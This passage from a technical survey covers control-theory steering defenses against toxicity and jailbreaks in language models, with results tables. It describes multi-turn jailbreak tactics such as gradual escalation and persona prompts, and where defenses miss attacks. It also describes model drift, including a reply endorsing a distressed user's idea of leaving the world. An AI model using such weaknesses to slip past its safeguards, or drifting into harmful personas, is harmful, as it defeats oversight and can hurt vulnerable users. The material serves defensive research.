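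The theorem doesn't cover the deployed rule, because the bound assumes that the controller responds to the whole of δ. The deployed rule responds only to the part along v, so errors in every other direction go uncorrected unless the layers shrink them.

A-LQR reduced toxicity more than the other methods on most models. The comparison also included S-PID, a PID controller that uses the same target and live readings as A-LQR. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, with perplexity in parentheses. Perplexity measures how poorly a second model predicts the text, and very high values usually mean the text is incoherent.

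| Model | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | PID Steering | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40 (8.9) | 0.18 (31.9) | 1.50 (12.7) | 0.04 (192.0) | 0.04 (11.9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 (9.0) | 0.50 (8.7) | 0.86 (8.2) | 0.80 (11.7) | 0.18 (12.3) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 (9.0) | 0.04 (23.0) | 0.34 (12.7) | 0.66 (375.9) | 0.12 (22.4) |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 (6.7) | 0.72 (7.9) | 0.70 (7.6) | 0.66 (8.1) | 0.12 (8.4) |
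| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 (8.3) | 3.64 (10.0) | 3.52 (9.0) | 0.60 (8.2) | 0.12 (9.0) |

PID Steering's advantage over Mean-AcT mostly disappears here. PID Steering did worse than Mean-AcT on Gemma-2-2B, about as well on Llama-3-8B, and no better than the unsteered model on Qwen-2.5-14B. A competing team chose its settings, so these figures may understate its performance, but they are little evidence that the integral and derivative terms help reliably.

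Live feedback alone isn't enough either, as S-PID's perplexities on the two small Llama and Qwen models show. In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, S-PID reduced toxicity more than A-LQR at moderate targets, but on most models its text became incoherent when λ reached 2. A-LQR's text was still mostly varied at 2.5. But accurate tracking can't make up for a target that is too extreme. In a sweep of A-LQR's settings, raising Q made the controller track the target more closely, and the text quickly degraded.

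On Llama-3-8B, A-LQR slowed generation from 47 to about 34 tokens per second, and its feedback gains took up 2 GB of memory.

### How linear the layers are

A-LQR computes its gains once, around an average activation path, and uses them for every prompt. This works only if each layer's Jacobian is similar from prompt to prompt. To check this, the researchers sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and scored the similarity of every pair from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, scores reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and were lower in the middle. For prompts about a single topic, scores in the middle layers were around 0.5.

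A score of 0.5 is well above chance but leaves a lot of room for error, and the middle layers are where other researchers have found steering most effective. The score compares the directions in which a layer's output moves most and how far it moves, but not which changes to the input cause the movement, so two layers could score 1 and still respond differently to the same steering vector.

The researchers also had the full LQR controller track reference paths and compared the tracking error with their bound. The error stayed below the bound at every layer in ten runs on Gemma-2-2B. However, they had estimated the curvature L from the largest value in a sample, so a new prompt could exceed that estimate. With jailbreak-style prompts, the bound became looser but tracking remained stable. None of these existing prompts had been optimized to make the linear model fail.

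### LiSeCo's minimal correction

Linear Semantic Control (LiSeCo) doesn't need to predict what the layers will do. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, train a linear probe at each layer to estimate how likely the text is to be, say, toxic. The probe computes W·x, where W is its list of weights, and converts the result into a probability. The designer sets a maximum probability p. If the reading is within the limit, LiSeCo does nothing. Otherwise it adds

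θ = [ln(p/(1 − p)) − W·x]/‖W‖² · W

This is the smallest change that brings the reading down to p. Suppose W = (3, 4) and W·x = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. If p = 0.5, the logarithm is zero, so θ = −(2/25)·(3, 4) = (−0.24, −0.32). W·x then becomes 2 − 0.72 − 1.28 = 0, which gives a probability of 0.5.

The guarantee is exact at every layer where LiSeCo acts, however nonlinear the layers are, because the rule measures and corrects the activation at the same point. It also holds for any prompt, including an attacker's. But it covers only the probe's output. The toxicity probes were about 90% accurate and the sentiment probes about 80%, so some activations inside the allowed region still lead to toxic text. Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that extending the guarantee to the text requires much stricter assumptions.

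The correction also stops exactly at the limit, leaving no safety margin. The next layer can push the activation back out, and nothing checks it after the last controlled layer. Cheng and Amo Alonso first formulated the problem as in LQR, choosing all the corrections together to keep their total size small. Solving this for each token was too slow, so they minimize each layer's correction separately, which may make the total larger than necessary. Barrier constraints use a similar allowed region but limit how activations move from one token to the next.

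Cheng and Amo Alonso report that LiSeCo reduced toxicity and negative sentiment about as well as existing methods and produced the most natural text. The same classifier labeled the probes' training data and scored the final text, so the tests show whether controlling the activations also controls that classifier's scores, but not whether those scores are correct.

### When a proportional rule overcorrects

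Suppose that a rule measures each prompt's own error along v at every layer and removes a fraction K of it. Let g be the share of a change along v that is still there at the next layer's reading. Then, apart from disturbances,

e(k+1) = g(1 − K)·e(k)

For positive g, there is no overshoot as long as K is at most 1. Above 1, the error changes sign at every layer, and if K is above 1 + 1/g, the error also grows. When the layers pass changes on unaltered, g is 1 and the upper limit on K is 2, as for the thermostat. If they enlarge changes by half, g is 1.5 and the limit falls to 1.67. At g = 4.3, the worst case implied for Gemma-2-9B, K must be between 0.77 and 1.23 to keep the error from growing. Below 0.77, the correction leaves so much error that the next layer makes it larger than it was before the correction.

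These limits assume a fresh reading at every layer. An older reading doesn't include the latest corrections, so the rule repeats them. The table gives the limits for g = 1 in a 32-layer model.

| Reading used for each correction | Overshoots if K is above | Error grows if K is above |
|---|---|---|
| Current layer | 1 | 2 |
| One layer earlier | 0.25 | 1 |
| Two layers earlier | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Once, before any steering | 0.03 | 0.06 |

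In the last row, the rule applies the same correction 32 times, removing 32K times the original error. The activation overshoots the target when K is above 1/32, and ends up further from it than it started when K is above 2/32. The activation doesn't oscillate, because no reading reverses the correction.

AdaSteer steers every layer with a strength computed from unsteered activations. On LLaMA-3.1, which has 32 layers, its strength toward refusal is between 0.08 and 0.22 of the average gap between activations for refused and answered prompts. If the gap were the same at every layer and later layers counteracted none of the push, the total would be 2.6 to 7 times that gap. The real total is probably different, since the gap varies with depth and later layers may counteract some of the push. Still, this accumulation would explain why such small strengths are enough to make the model refuse.

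If a one-sided rule like ASTRA's acted at every layer, its reading couldn't oscillate, because the rule would switch off after the first overshoot. But with g = 1, nothing in the later layers would undo that overshoot.

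## Keeping activations inside a learned safe region

LiSeCo lets an activation move freely until it crosses a limit, then moves it back to the limit. A barrier function also forces the state to slow down as it nears the edge of the safe region. Engineers use barrier functions in cars, quadrotors and walking robots. BarrierSteer uses them to defend language models against jailbreaks.

### Barrier functions

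Suppose the pipes in the thermostat's room might freeze below 5 °C. Let b be the temperature minus 5. The safe set is then every state with b ≥ 0. In the 1940s, Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a set exactly when b is not falling anywhere on the set's edge. The modern version, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey, applies a condition everywhere:

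db/dt ≥ −α·b

With α = 0.5 per hour, the temperature may fall by up to 5 degrees per hour at 15 °C, by up to 1 degree per hour at 7 °C, and not at all at 5 °C. As a result, b can't fall below b(0)·e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. A state that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, a property called forward invariance. The condition also brings the system back after a disturbance. If the temperature drops to 3 °C, b is −2, so the temperature has to rise by at least 1 degree per hour.

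The function b is a control barrier function if, at every state, some available control input satisfies the condition. If a heater is too weak for a cold night, for example, no setting would satisfy it. When several inputs qualify, the controller picks the one closest to the input it would have used without the condition.

The guarantee assumes that the controller acts continuously. A thermostat that acts once an hour with α = 2.5 would allow a fall of 5 degrees per hour at 7 °C, and might find the room at 2 °C an hour later. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive stricter conditions for controllers that hold their input fixed between readings. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use a version for systems that move in steps:

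b(next state) ≥ a·b(current state), with a between 0 and 1

This suits a language model better, because a defense acts once per token. But the controller has to predict the next state, which requires an accurate model of the system it controls. Disturbances weaken the guarantee further. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves only that a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the safe set.

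### How BarrierSteer learns its boundary

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) learn b from examples because nobody can write a formula for it that separates harmful from harmless text. They took 400 harmful behaviors from HarmBench, a benchmark for jailbreak defenses, and set aside 80 for testing. For the other 320, they generated prompts with nine attack methods and ran the undefended model on them. A classifier then labeled each answer safe or unsafe.

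The training data are the layer-20 activations at every token of these answers, about 2.75 million per model. Each activation gets the label of the whole answer, so even the activation at the word "the" is labeled unsafe if the answer is harmful.

Tran and colleagues train four small neural networks, b₁ to b₄, which each turn an activation into one number. A safe activation should make all four numbers non-negative, and an unsafe one should make at least one of them fall below −ε, where ε is a margin. The training loss adds up the shortfalls:

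- for each safe activation, max(0, −b_k), summed over the four networks
- for each unsafe activation, max(0, min b_k + ε), multiplied by a weight

This loss trains a classifier and has no term for how activations move from one token to the next, which is what the barrier condition constrains. Tran and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the controller can move the activation in any direction, so some correction satisfies the condition wherever b has a nonzero slope. Even for systems with known dynamics, a learned barrier needs checking after training. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) warns that a network can violate the barrier conditions between its training points even if its training loss is zero.

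### The smallest correction

BarrierSteer acts only when at least one b_k is negative. It takes the change from the previous token's activation to the current one, v = h(t) − h(t−1), as the activation's velocity. It then finds the velocity u closest to v that satisfies

∇b·u + α·b ≥ 0

The gradient ∇b lists how fast b rises with each entry of the activation. For a single barrier, the solution is

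u = v + max(0, −∇b·v − α·b)/‖∇b‖² · ∇b

The corrected activation is h(t−1) + u. The table shows what happens to b in the simplest case, a barrier with a constant slope of 1.

| b at previous token | b at current token | Corrected b, α = 0.01 | Corrected b, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1.02 | 3 |
| −2 | −2 | −1.98 | 0 |
| −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first row, the activation has just left the safe set, and the correction mostly undoes the last step, even when α is tiny. In the second row, the activation was already unsafe and hasn't moved, so α alone determines the size of the correction. In the third row, the activation is still unsafe but is moving toward safety fast enough that BarrierSteer applies no correction.

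Unlike AdaSteer, BarrierSteer puts no upper limit on its correction. The correction's size is the shortfall divided by the length of the gradient, so it can become very large where b is negative but nearly flat.

### Merging several barriers

Finding the smallest correction that satisfies several barriers at once is slow in a space with thousands of dimensions. BarrierSteer therefore merges them into one:

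B = −(1/κ)·ln(Σ e^(−κ·b_k))

B is never larger than the smallest b_k, so if B is non-negative, every b_k is too. The constant κ sets how close B is to the smallest b_k. If n barriers all have the same value b, then B = b − ln(n)/κ. With four barriers and κ = 100, the setting in the main tests, B is 0.014 below b.

Merging also lets a designer train barriers separately. Tran and colleagues trained one for each of 14 categories of harm and tested them on Qwen2-1.5B. Without a defense, the model gave harmful answers to 22.77% of the test prompts. That rate averaged 4.74% with a single barrier and fell to 0.86% with all 14 merged.

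The merged result depends heavily on κ, which was 0.01 in this test. At κ = 50, the harmful rate was 7.59%, worse than the average for a single barrier. Tran and colleagues explain that a small κ takes more of the categories into account. But with 14 barriers and κ = 0.01, ln(n)/κ is 264. Unless the individual readings are in the hundreds, B is far into the unsafe range for any activation, which makes the correction much stronger. Some of the improvement may come from this stronger correction, and the test didn't measure over-refusal. In a separate test on Gemma-2-9B, lowering κ from 100 to 1 reduced MMLU accuracy from 71.0% to 44.3%, which supports this explanation.

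### SaP, the slower predecessor

BarrierSteer builds on SaP (Safety Polytope), which Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, introduced. SaP first converts the activation into 16,384 features z, using a linear map that replaces negative results with zero. It calls an activation safe if it meets every one of a set of linear constraints:

φ_k·z ≤ ξ_k

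Each constraint allows one side of a flat boundary, and together they enclose a polytope, a many-sided region with flat faces. The boundaries are flat in the feature space, but in the original activation space they bend wherever a feature switches on or off. Tran and colleagues criticize SaP for its linear boundaries, but because of this bending, the difference from BarrierSteer's curved boundaries is one of degree. Removing the feature map, which produces the bending, raised the average attack success rate on Ministral-8B from 1.7% to 51.5%.

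Because SaP has no formula for the correction, it takes 100 gradient steps at each unsafe token to find a nearby activation that meets the constraints. On Qwen2-1.5B, Tran and colleagues measured 191 milliseconds per steered token for SaP and 2.4 milliseconds for BarrierSteer. Generating a set of answers took 35 seconds with no defense, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

Chen and colleagues also found that an accurate classifier can work poorly for steering. On Llama2-7B, an ordinary neural classifier was 97.3% accurate at separating safe from unsafe activations, while SaP's polytope was 91.2% accurate. Yet GCG attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time when the classifier guided the correction, compared with 0.4% for the polytope. Accuracy only measures whether the classifier's output has the right sign on each side of the boundary, but the correction follows the slope of that output, which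 may not lead to safe text even when the signs are right.

SaP's low attack success rates don't always mean good answers. Under many attacks, particularly on Ministral-8B, SaP made the model write incoherent text.

### What Theorem 1 proves

In Theorem 1, Tran and colleagues state that the correction satisfies the barrier condition for the merged barrier B. An activation inside the learned safe set stays there, and if it is outside, its violation of the barrier is multiplied by at most e^(−α) with each token. At α = 0.01, the guaranteed reduction is about 1% per token, so halving the violation could take about 69 tokens. They acknowledge that a single correction may leave the activation outside the safe set.

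Like LiSeCo's guarantee, the theorem covers only the learned set, which may not correctly separate harmful text from harmless text. The training examples cover a tiny part of what a model can write, and the layers after layer 20 can turn an activation that the barrier classifies as safe into harmful text. An attacker may also find directions that change the activation without affecting b. A larger safety margin might not solve this. In control problems, *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) found that learned barriers that better satisfied the conditions tended to cover less of the state space.

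Applying the barrier to the text instead of the activations can narrow the gap. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, describes a filter that removes undesirable words from the model's choices for the next token. This filter doesn't depend on safe activations producing safe text, but it still relies on a classifier to decide which text is harmful.

The theorem's other weakness is its model of the system being controlled, which assumes that the controller sets the activation's velocity and that the activation then continues from its corrected position. In a transformer, the lower layers compute the next token's layer-20 activation afresh from the text, so the correction can affect that activation only by changing which word the model chooses, as with ASTRA. A 1% improvement at one token therefore doesn't carry over to the next, and the improvements can't build up as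 the theorem predicts.

The proof also doesn't match BarrierSteer's update rule, because it measures progress from the current activation while the rule starts from the previous one. In the last row of the table above, the theorem would require b to rise from −1 to at least −0.99, but the rule makes no correction.

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) models more of the transformer. It treats depth as continuous time, applies the correction to the first token and measures the toxicity of the last. Because the correction reaches the last token only through attention, it directly changes b's second derivative rather than its first, which requires a second-order version of the barrier condition. The method also keeps b above a positive margin, because an ordinary barrier lets the state come arbitrarily close to the edge of the safe region.

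Singh and colleagues tested their method on a simulated transformer with two tokens and one attention head, using 150 starting points. The median closest distance to the edge of the safe set was 0.340, compared with 0.080 for an ordinary barrier. No run left the safe set, but 1.3% of runs crossed the 0.1 margin, which their theorem rules out. They suggest that this happened because the simulation updated the correction at intervals, while the theorem assumes continuous updates. They state that their guarantees cover the idealized model and the toxicity score, not a deployed language model.

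### Results on four models

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on the 80 behaviors they had kept out of training. The static attacks came from the same nine methods they had used to make the training data, so these results show that the barrier generalizes to new requests, but not whether it generalizes to new kinds of attack. They also used one defense-aware attack, which they had not used in training. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

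| Model | Static, no defense | Static, BarrierSteer | Defense-aware, no defense | Defense-aware, SaP | Defense-aware, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50 | 0.00 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 53.0 (±23.0) |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19 | 0.83 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 19.6 (±2.6) |
| Llama2-7B | 6.06 | 1.28 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 1.6 (±0.9) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89 | 0.66 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 24.8 (±1.8) |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all the static attacks on every model. Against the defense-aware attack, its performance ranged from excellent on Llama2-7B to weak on Gemma-2-9B, where no static attack had succeeded, so the static results did not predict the defense-aware ones. The defense-aware attack was optimized against the defense and was also unlike anything in the training data, and either could explain the difference.

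The average attack success rate can also be low even when one training run fails badly. On Ministral-8B, the static attack AutoDAN succeeded 6.5% of the time on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14.53. Those two numbers are possible only if AutoDAN never succeeded in four of the runs and succeeded 32.5% of the time in the fifth.

The strength needed also varies between models. Tran and colleagues report a setting of α = 0.01 for all four models, but their results for every model except Qwen2-1.5B match α = 0.1 in their sweep. At 0.01, the defense-aware attack succeeded 73.0% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, 61.3% on Ministral-8B and 18.7% on Llama2-7B. On Gemma-2-9B, it succeeded at least 53% of the time at all seven strengths they tried.

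On Llama2-7B, the same type of optimized attack succeeded against SaP 2% of the time in Chen and colleagues' experiments but 76% of the time in Tran and colleagues' experiments. Tran and colleagues attribute differences from the published SaP results to their stricter test, which separates the training behaviors from the test behaviors. SaP was also a competing baseline in their experiments, so they may not have used its best settings.

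The side effects at these settings were mostly small. Over-refusal rose by 0.6 to 4 percentage points, and MMLU accuracy fell by less than 2 points on every model. The exception was Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, which fell from 24.94% to 12.95%. Reducing α to 0.001 didn't help, and SaP and two fixed-vector methods scored between 12.4% and 13.1%. The loss may therefore come from something these methods share, perhaps how they were tested, rather than from the size of the barrier's corrections.

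### The price of a stronger correction

On Qwen2-1.5B, a larger α made the defense-aware attack much less successful but also made the model much less useful. The table gives percentages.

| α | Static attacks | Defense-aware attack | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 56.80 | 28.00 | 55.72 | 13.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 24.80 | 29.44 | 55.65 | 12.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 12.67 | 60.13 | 50.24 | 12.36 |
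| 0.3 | 0.04 | 1.33 | 69.73 | 43.59 | 10.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 2.67 | 76.93 | 37.80 | 7.25 |

The static attacks failed even at α = 0.001, where the rule requires almost no progress toward safety. The formula suggests that the correction at such a low α mainly cancels movement away from safety, as in the first row of the earlier example, and that may be enough to stop an ordinary jailbreak. Stopping the defense-aware attack required a larger α.

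The fall in MMLU accuracy also shows that the learned boundary has errors. BarrierSteer makes no correction while every b_k is non-negative, so α can affect a harmless exam question only if the barrier classifies some of the question's activations as unsafe. These misclassifications do little harm at low α, but each does more as α increases.

### Testing detection and correction separately

A defense with a barrier can fail because it doesn't detect an attack or because its correction doesn't work. Tran and colleagues tested the correction on Gemma-2-9B with static attacks. They kept the learned barrier as a trigger but replaced BarrierSteer's correction with a fixed one, much like CAST's.

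| Defense | Static attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 19.50% |
| Barrier triggers adding a fixed vector | 18.17% |
| Barrier triggers removing a fixed direction | 12.50% |
| BarrierSteer | 0.00% |

All three defenses used the same detector, so the improvement came from computing a separate correction for each activation. But the fixed vector was a weak baseline, since even adding it at every token lowered the attack success rate only to 19.00%. A gate with a well-chosen refusal vector might do better.

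Chen and colleagues ran the opposite test on SaP. They kept its detector but replaced the correction with a refusal, making the model output "Sorry" as soon as a token's activation left the polytope. On Ministral-8B, the optimized attack succeeded 14% of the time against steering and never against refusal, so the detector had caught attacks that the correction failed to stop. On Qwen2-1.5B, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against steering and still 90% against refusal, so most of the attacks probably got past the detector. Refusal also did much more damage when the detector was wrong, reducing Ministral-8B's MMLU accuracy from 63.4% to 28.5%, while steering left it at 63.3%.

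In BarrierSteer's strength sweeps on Qwen2-1.5B, a stronger correction stopped nearly all the defense-aware attacks, so the barrier must have been detecting them. On Gemma-2-9B, the attack still succeeded 67% of the time at α = 1, even though the correction was strong enough to lower MMLU accuracy from 71.9% to 65.3%. Either the barrier classified most of those attacks as safe, or moving the activation along the barrier's gradient didn't change what the model wrote, and a higher gain wouldn't fix either problem.

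## Drift over long answers and conversations

A model generates each token from the text so far, including its own output, so an error that steering doesn't correct can affect a sentence, then the rest of the answer, then the user's next message. This is the slowest feedback loop in a steered model, and multi-turn jailbreaks exploit it.

### How errors return through the text

Let x be how far the model has moved from its usual behavior. Suppose that each turn keeps a share a of the existing shift and adds a new push d, which could come from the user's wording or from an error the defense leaves behind:

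x(t+1) = a·x(t) + d

The table starts from x = 0 with d = 1.

| Share carried over, a | x after 10 turns | x after 20 turns | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 8.8 | Settles at 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 20 | Grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | Grows faster and faster |

Drift in this loop accumulates in the text, not in the parameters as it does in an adaptive controller, so a new conversation starts from zero. A defense that reads only the first prompt can offset a predictable push, but it never measures x, so it can't correct a small leftover error as it builds up.

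The first prompt of a multi-turn attack also gives a defense little to detect. In an example from *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025), the user first asks why people like heist movies, then asks how the characters plan, and finally requests a plan for a heist. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to list signs of manipulation before each reply. During multi-turn attacks, the model found at least one sign on 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns.

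*SafeDialBench* (2025) reports that models' safety scores hold steady for three or four turns and then fall sharply. This pattern would appear if x grows gradually and the model keeps refusing until x passes some threshold. *One Turn Too Late* therefore tries to find the earliest turn at which the model's next reply, combined with its earlier ones, would give the user enough to cause harm.

### The Assistant Axis

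To measure x, a defense needs a reading that tracks the model's usual behavior. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found one in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, using five prompts per character. A judge model filtered out answers that didn't fit the role. They then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each character.

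Principal component analysis showed that the vectors varied most along a direction running from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The models' ordinary replies were close to the consultant end. The characters' positions along this direction were similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

Lu and colleagues then defined the axis more directly, as a difference-in-means vector at each layer:

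v = (mean for ordinary Assistant replies) − (mean over fully played characters)

Steering along v away from the Assistant end made the models more willing to claim a human name or a life history, and strong steering in that direction often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the Assistant end made jailbreaks less effective. The jailbreaks tested told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, they succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a persona.

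### What makes a conversation drift

Lu and colleagues had three other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, although the simulated users weren't attempting a jailbreak.

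The researchers also tested how well the content of a user's message predicted the model's next position on the axis. It explained 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. If each message added a push to wherever the model already was, its content should have predicted the change well. The results fit a model whose position depends mostly on the latest message, with little of the shift carrying over inside the model. Much of the carry-over may come through the user, whose next message responds to the model's last reply. The evidence is indirect, because messages within a conversation resemble each other and one message also reveals the subject of the whole exchange.

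In one of their conversations, Qwen began by playing a broker of insider information and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its reading returned to the Assistant range, and it then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

Other experiments suggest that drift often levels off. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on 20 topics. Each model's final replies clustered in a characteristic region, and repeated runs ended in similar places. Twenty turns are too few to rule out slower drift, and the study measured the content and style of the text rather than its safety. A conversation can settle far from where it began. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's report that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4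 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages.

Models' behavior is less stable in real coding sessions than the simulated ones suggested. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) copied the context of a long programming session at 12 points and asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. The control replaced the session with meaningless text of the same length. In 17 of 23 models, answers after the real session scored at least 0.3 points lower for assistant-like style, on a scale from 0 to 3. For example, a model that normally denied having preferences might say it preferred Python. This is a change in style, not a safety failure, and the study didn't measure the Assistant Axis.

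The change was often present at the first measurement and didn't grow steadily afterwards. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects, so the cause is probably the kind of text in the context rather than compounding errors. One short exchange that reminded the model of its role and gave an example answer restored the usual style in nearly all the models that Ding and colleagues tested this way. Control exchanges suggested that the reminder's exact content might not matter.

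### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues use the axis for a defense they call activation capping. At each chosen layer it applies

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the reading along the axis and τ is the lowest reading allowed. Suppose that v has length 1 and τ is 10. A reading of 12 gives min(2, 0) = 0, so nothing changes. A reading of 7 gives −3, and the rule adds 3v, which brings the reading up to exactly 10.

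Capping makes no correction while the reading along the Assistant Axis stays within a set range, which control theory calls a dead zone. The edge of that range is a hard limit on the reading, and the correction can be as large as needed to enforce it. LiSeCo's minimal correction has the same form but uses a trained probe instead of the Assistant Axis. Capping takes a new reading at every layer where it acts and corrects exactly the shortfall, so it can't overshoot the limit. It also acts at every token, so it can respond to drift that begins late in a conversation.

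To choose τ, the researchers compared the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of readings from the role-playing data, which included ordinary replies. The 25th percentile gave the best compromise between safety and ability, and it was close to the average reading for ordinary Assistant replies. If those readings are spread evenly around their average, about half fall below τ, so capping would often make small corrections during normal use.

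Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, and reduced harmful responses to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Given the unsteered success rates above, about a quarter to a third of the attacks would still succeed after a 60% reduction.

The reduction did not meaningfully lower scores on tests of instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU Pro), math (GSM8K) or emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench), and some settings raised a few scores slightly. But the researchers chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and ability tests, which probably makes the results somewhat optimistic.

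None of the four tests measured role-play, where capping seems most likely to do damage. The axis measures distance from the Assistant, not harmfulness. Playing an angel and playing a demon move the model about equally far along it, but the demon leads to more harmful answers. Across thousands of role-playing openings, position on the axis correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn. Capping would therefore restrain some harmless characters and miss harm that doesn't involve a change of persona.

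The researchers also replayed several conversations that had gone badly. In one, a simulated user in emotional distress talked about leaving the world behind, and the unsteered Llama model's reply endorsed the idea. With capping, the reply acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people. The replays reused the user's original messages word for word, so they don't show how the capped model would handle a real user, who would respond to the new replies, or an attacker, who would change tactics.

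### SafeThink's early corrections

Drift also occurs within a single answer, especially in models that write out their reasoning first. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* (Ghosal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) presents SafeThink, a defense for reasoning models that take images as well as text. A separate safety model, Llama-Guard-3, scores each reasoning step from −1 to 1. If the score is below 0, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts the words "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again. SafeThink changes the text rather than the activations, but like capping, it intervenes only below a threshold.

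SafeThink reduced the attack success rate from 63.33% to 5.74% for LlamaV-o1 on the JailbreakV-28K benchmark, and from 69.07% to 5.65% for R1-Onevision on Hades, a set of attacks using images. R1-Onevision's accuracy on MathVista, a visual math test, barely changed (65.2% to 65.0%). Raising the threshold to 0.3 added little safety and lowered its MathVista accuracy to 61.4%.

In another experiment, Ghosal and colleagues limited SafeThink's interventions to the first few reasoning steps. A limit of one to three steps was enough to reduce the attack success rate to a low level on all three combinations of model and benchmark they tested. This agrees with *SafeSteer*'s results from steering only the start of an answer.

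The model mostly kept reasoning safely after SafeThink stopped, which suggests that safety doesn't depend on constant correction and that there is a stable safe region, where safe reasoning tends to lead to more safe reasoning. The unsafe region also seems to be stable. Without the inserted phrase, even the safest of up to 20 sampled next steps in a jailbroken answer scored below the safety threshold on average. With the phrase, two samples were enough. A short correction could therefore have a lasting effect by moving the model from the unsafe region to the safe one.

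But the inserted words remain in the context after SafeThink switches off, and the model can keep attending to them. The experiment therefore can't show whether the region is stable by itself or only because the phrase is still there. Deleting the phrase after the third step would be a more direct test. The experiment also didn't test how well the region withstands a new push, because the jailbreak was in the original prompt and nothing was added later. All the attacks were static, and the researchers chose the phrase using samples from the same four benchmarks they tested it on.

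### A barrier for whole conversations

Hu and colleagues apply a barrier function to the conversation instead of the activations. Their defense is a filter that blocks dangerous messages before they reach the model, so it also works with models whose activations the designer can't read. A sentence-embedding model first turns the user's message at turn k into a list of numbers u(k). A small neural network then updates a dialogue state x, which has 768 entries and starts at zero:

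x(k) = f(x(k−1), u(k))

A second network uses the state and the message to predict the embedding of the model's reply, and training adjusts both to make this prediction accurate. A third estimates how dangerous a reply to the new message would be. The training labels are scores from 1 to 5 that GPT-4o gave to replies in earlier attacks, where only 5 counts as unsafe. The danger reading is

h = (probability of a 5) − (probability of the likeliest safe score)

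The filter blocks the message if h + η is zero or more, where η is a safety margin. The barrier for a given state is the largest value of h + η over all reasonable next messages. If, at every turn, the barrier is negative and would remain negative after any of those messages, the theorem guarantees that the conversation stays safe.

The guarantee assumes that the learned networks are correct. It also requires finding the worst possible next message. Nobody can check every reasonable message, so Hu and colleagues assume that existing attack methods find the worst one. The proof therefore doesn't cover better attacks.

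Another weakness is that the state update uses the user's messages but not the model's replies. Control engineers often estimate a hidden state by predicting the next measurement and correcting the estimate when the prediction is wrong, but this filter makes no such correction. Its training conversations came from GPT-3.5-turbo, and if another model gives a more revealing answer to the same message, the state is still the same.

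The table gives results in percent for three multi-turn attacks. In ActorAttack, the attacker asks about people and things connected to the harmful goal. In Crescendo, the attacker escalates gradually, and in Opposite-day, the attacker asks how to prevent a harm and then requests the reverse.

| Test | Llama-3-8B, no filter | η = 0 | η = 0.001 | GPT-4o, no filter | η = 0 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
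| ActorAttack success | 42.5 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 60.0 | 21.0 | 3.5 |
| Crescendo success | 45.0 | 36.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 | 48.5 | 26.0 |
| Opposite-day success | 40.5 | 31.0 | 15.0 | 72.5 | 64.5 | 32.5 |
| MMLU accuracy | 66.0 | 64.5 | 46.7 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 62.7 |

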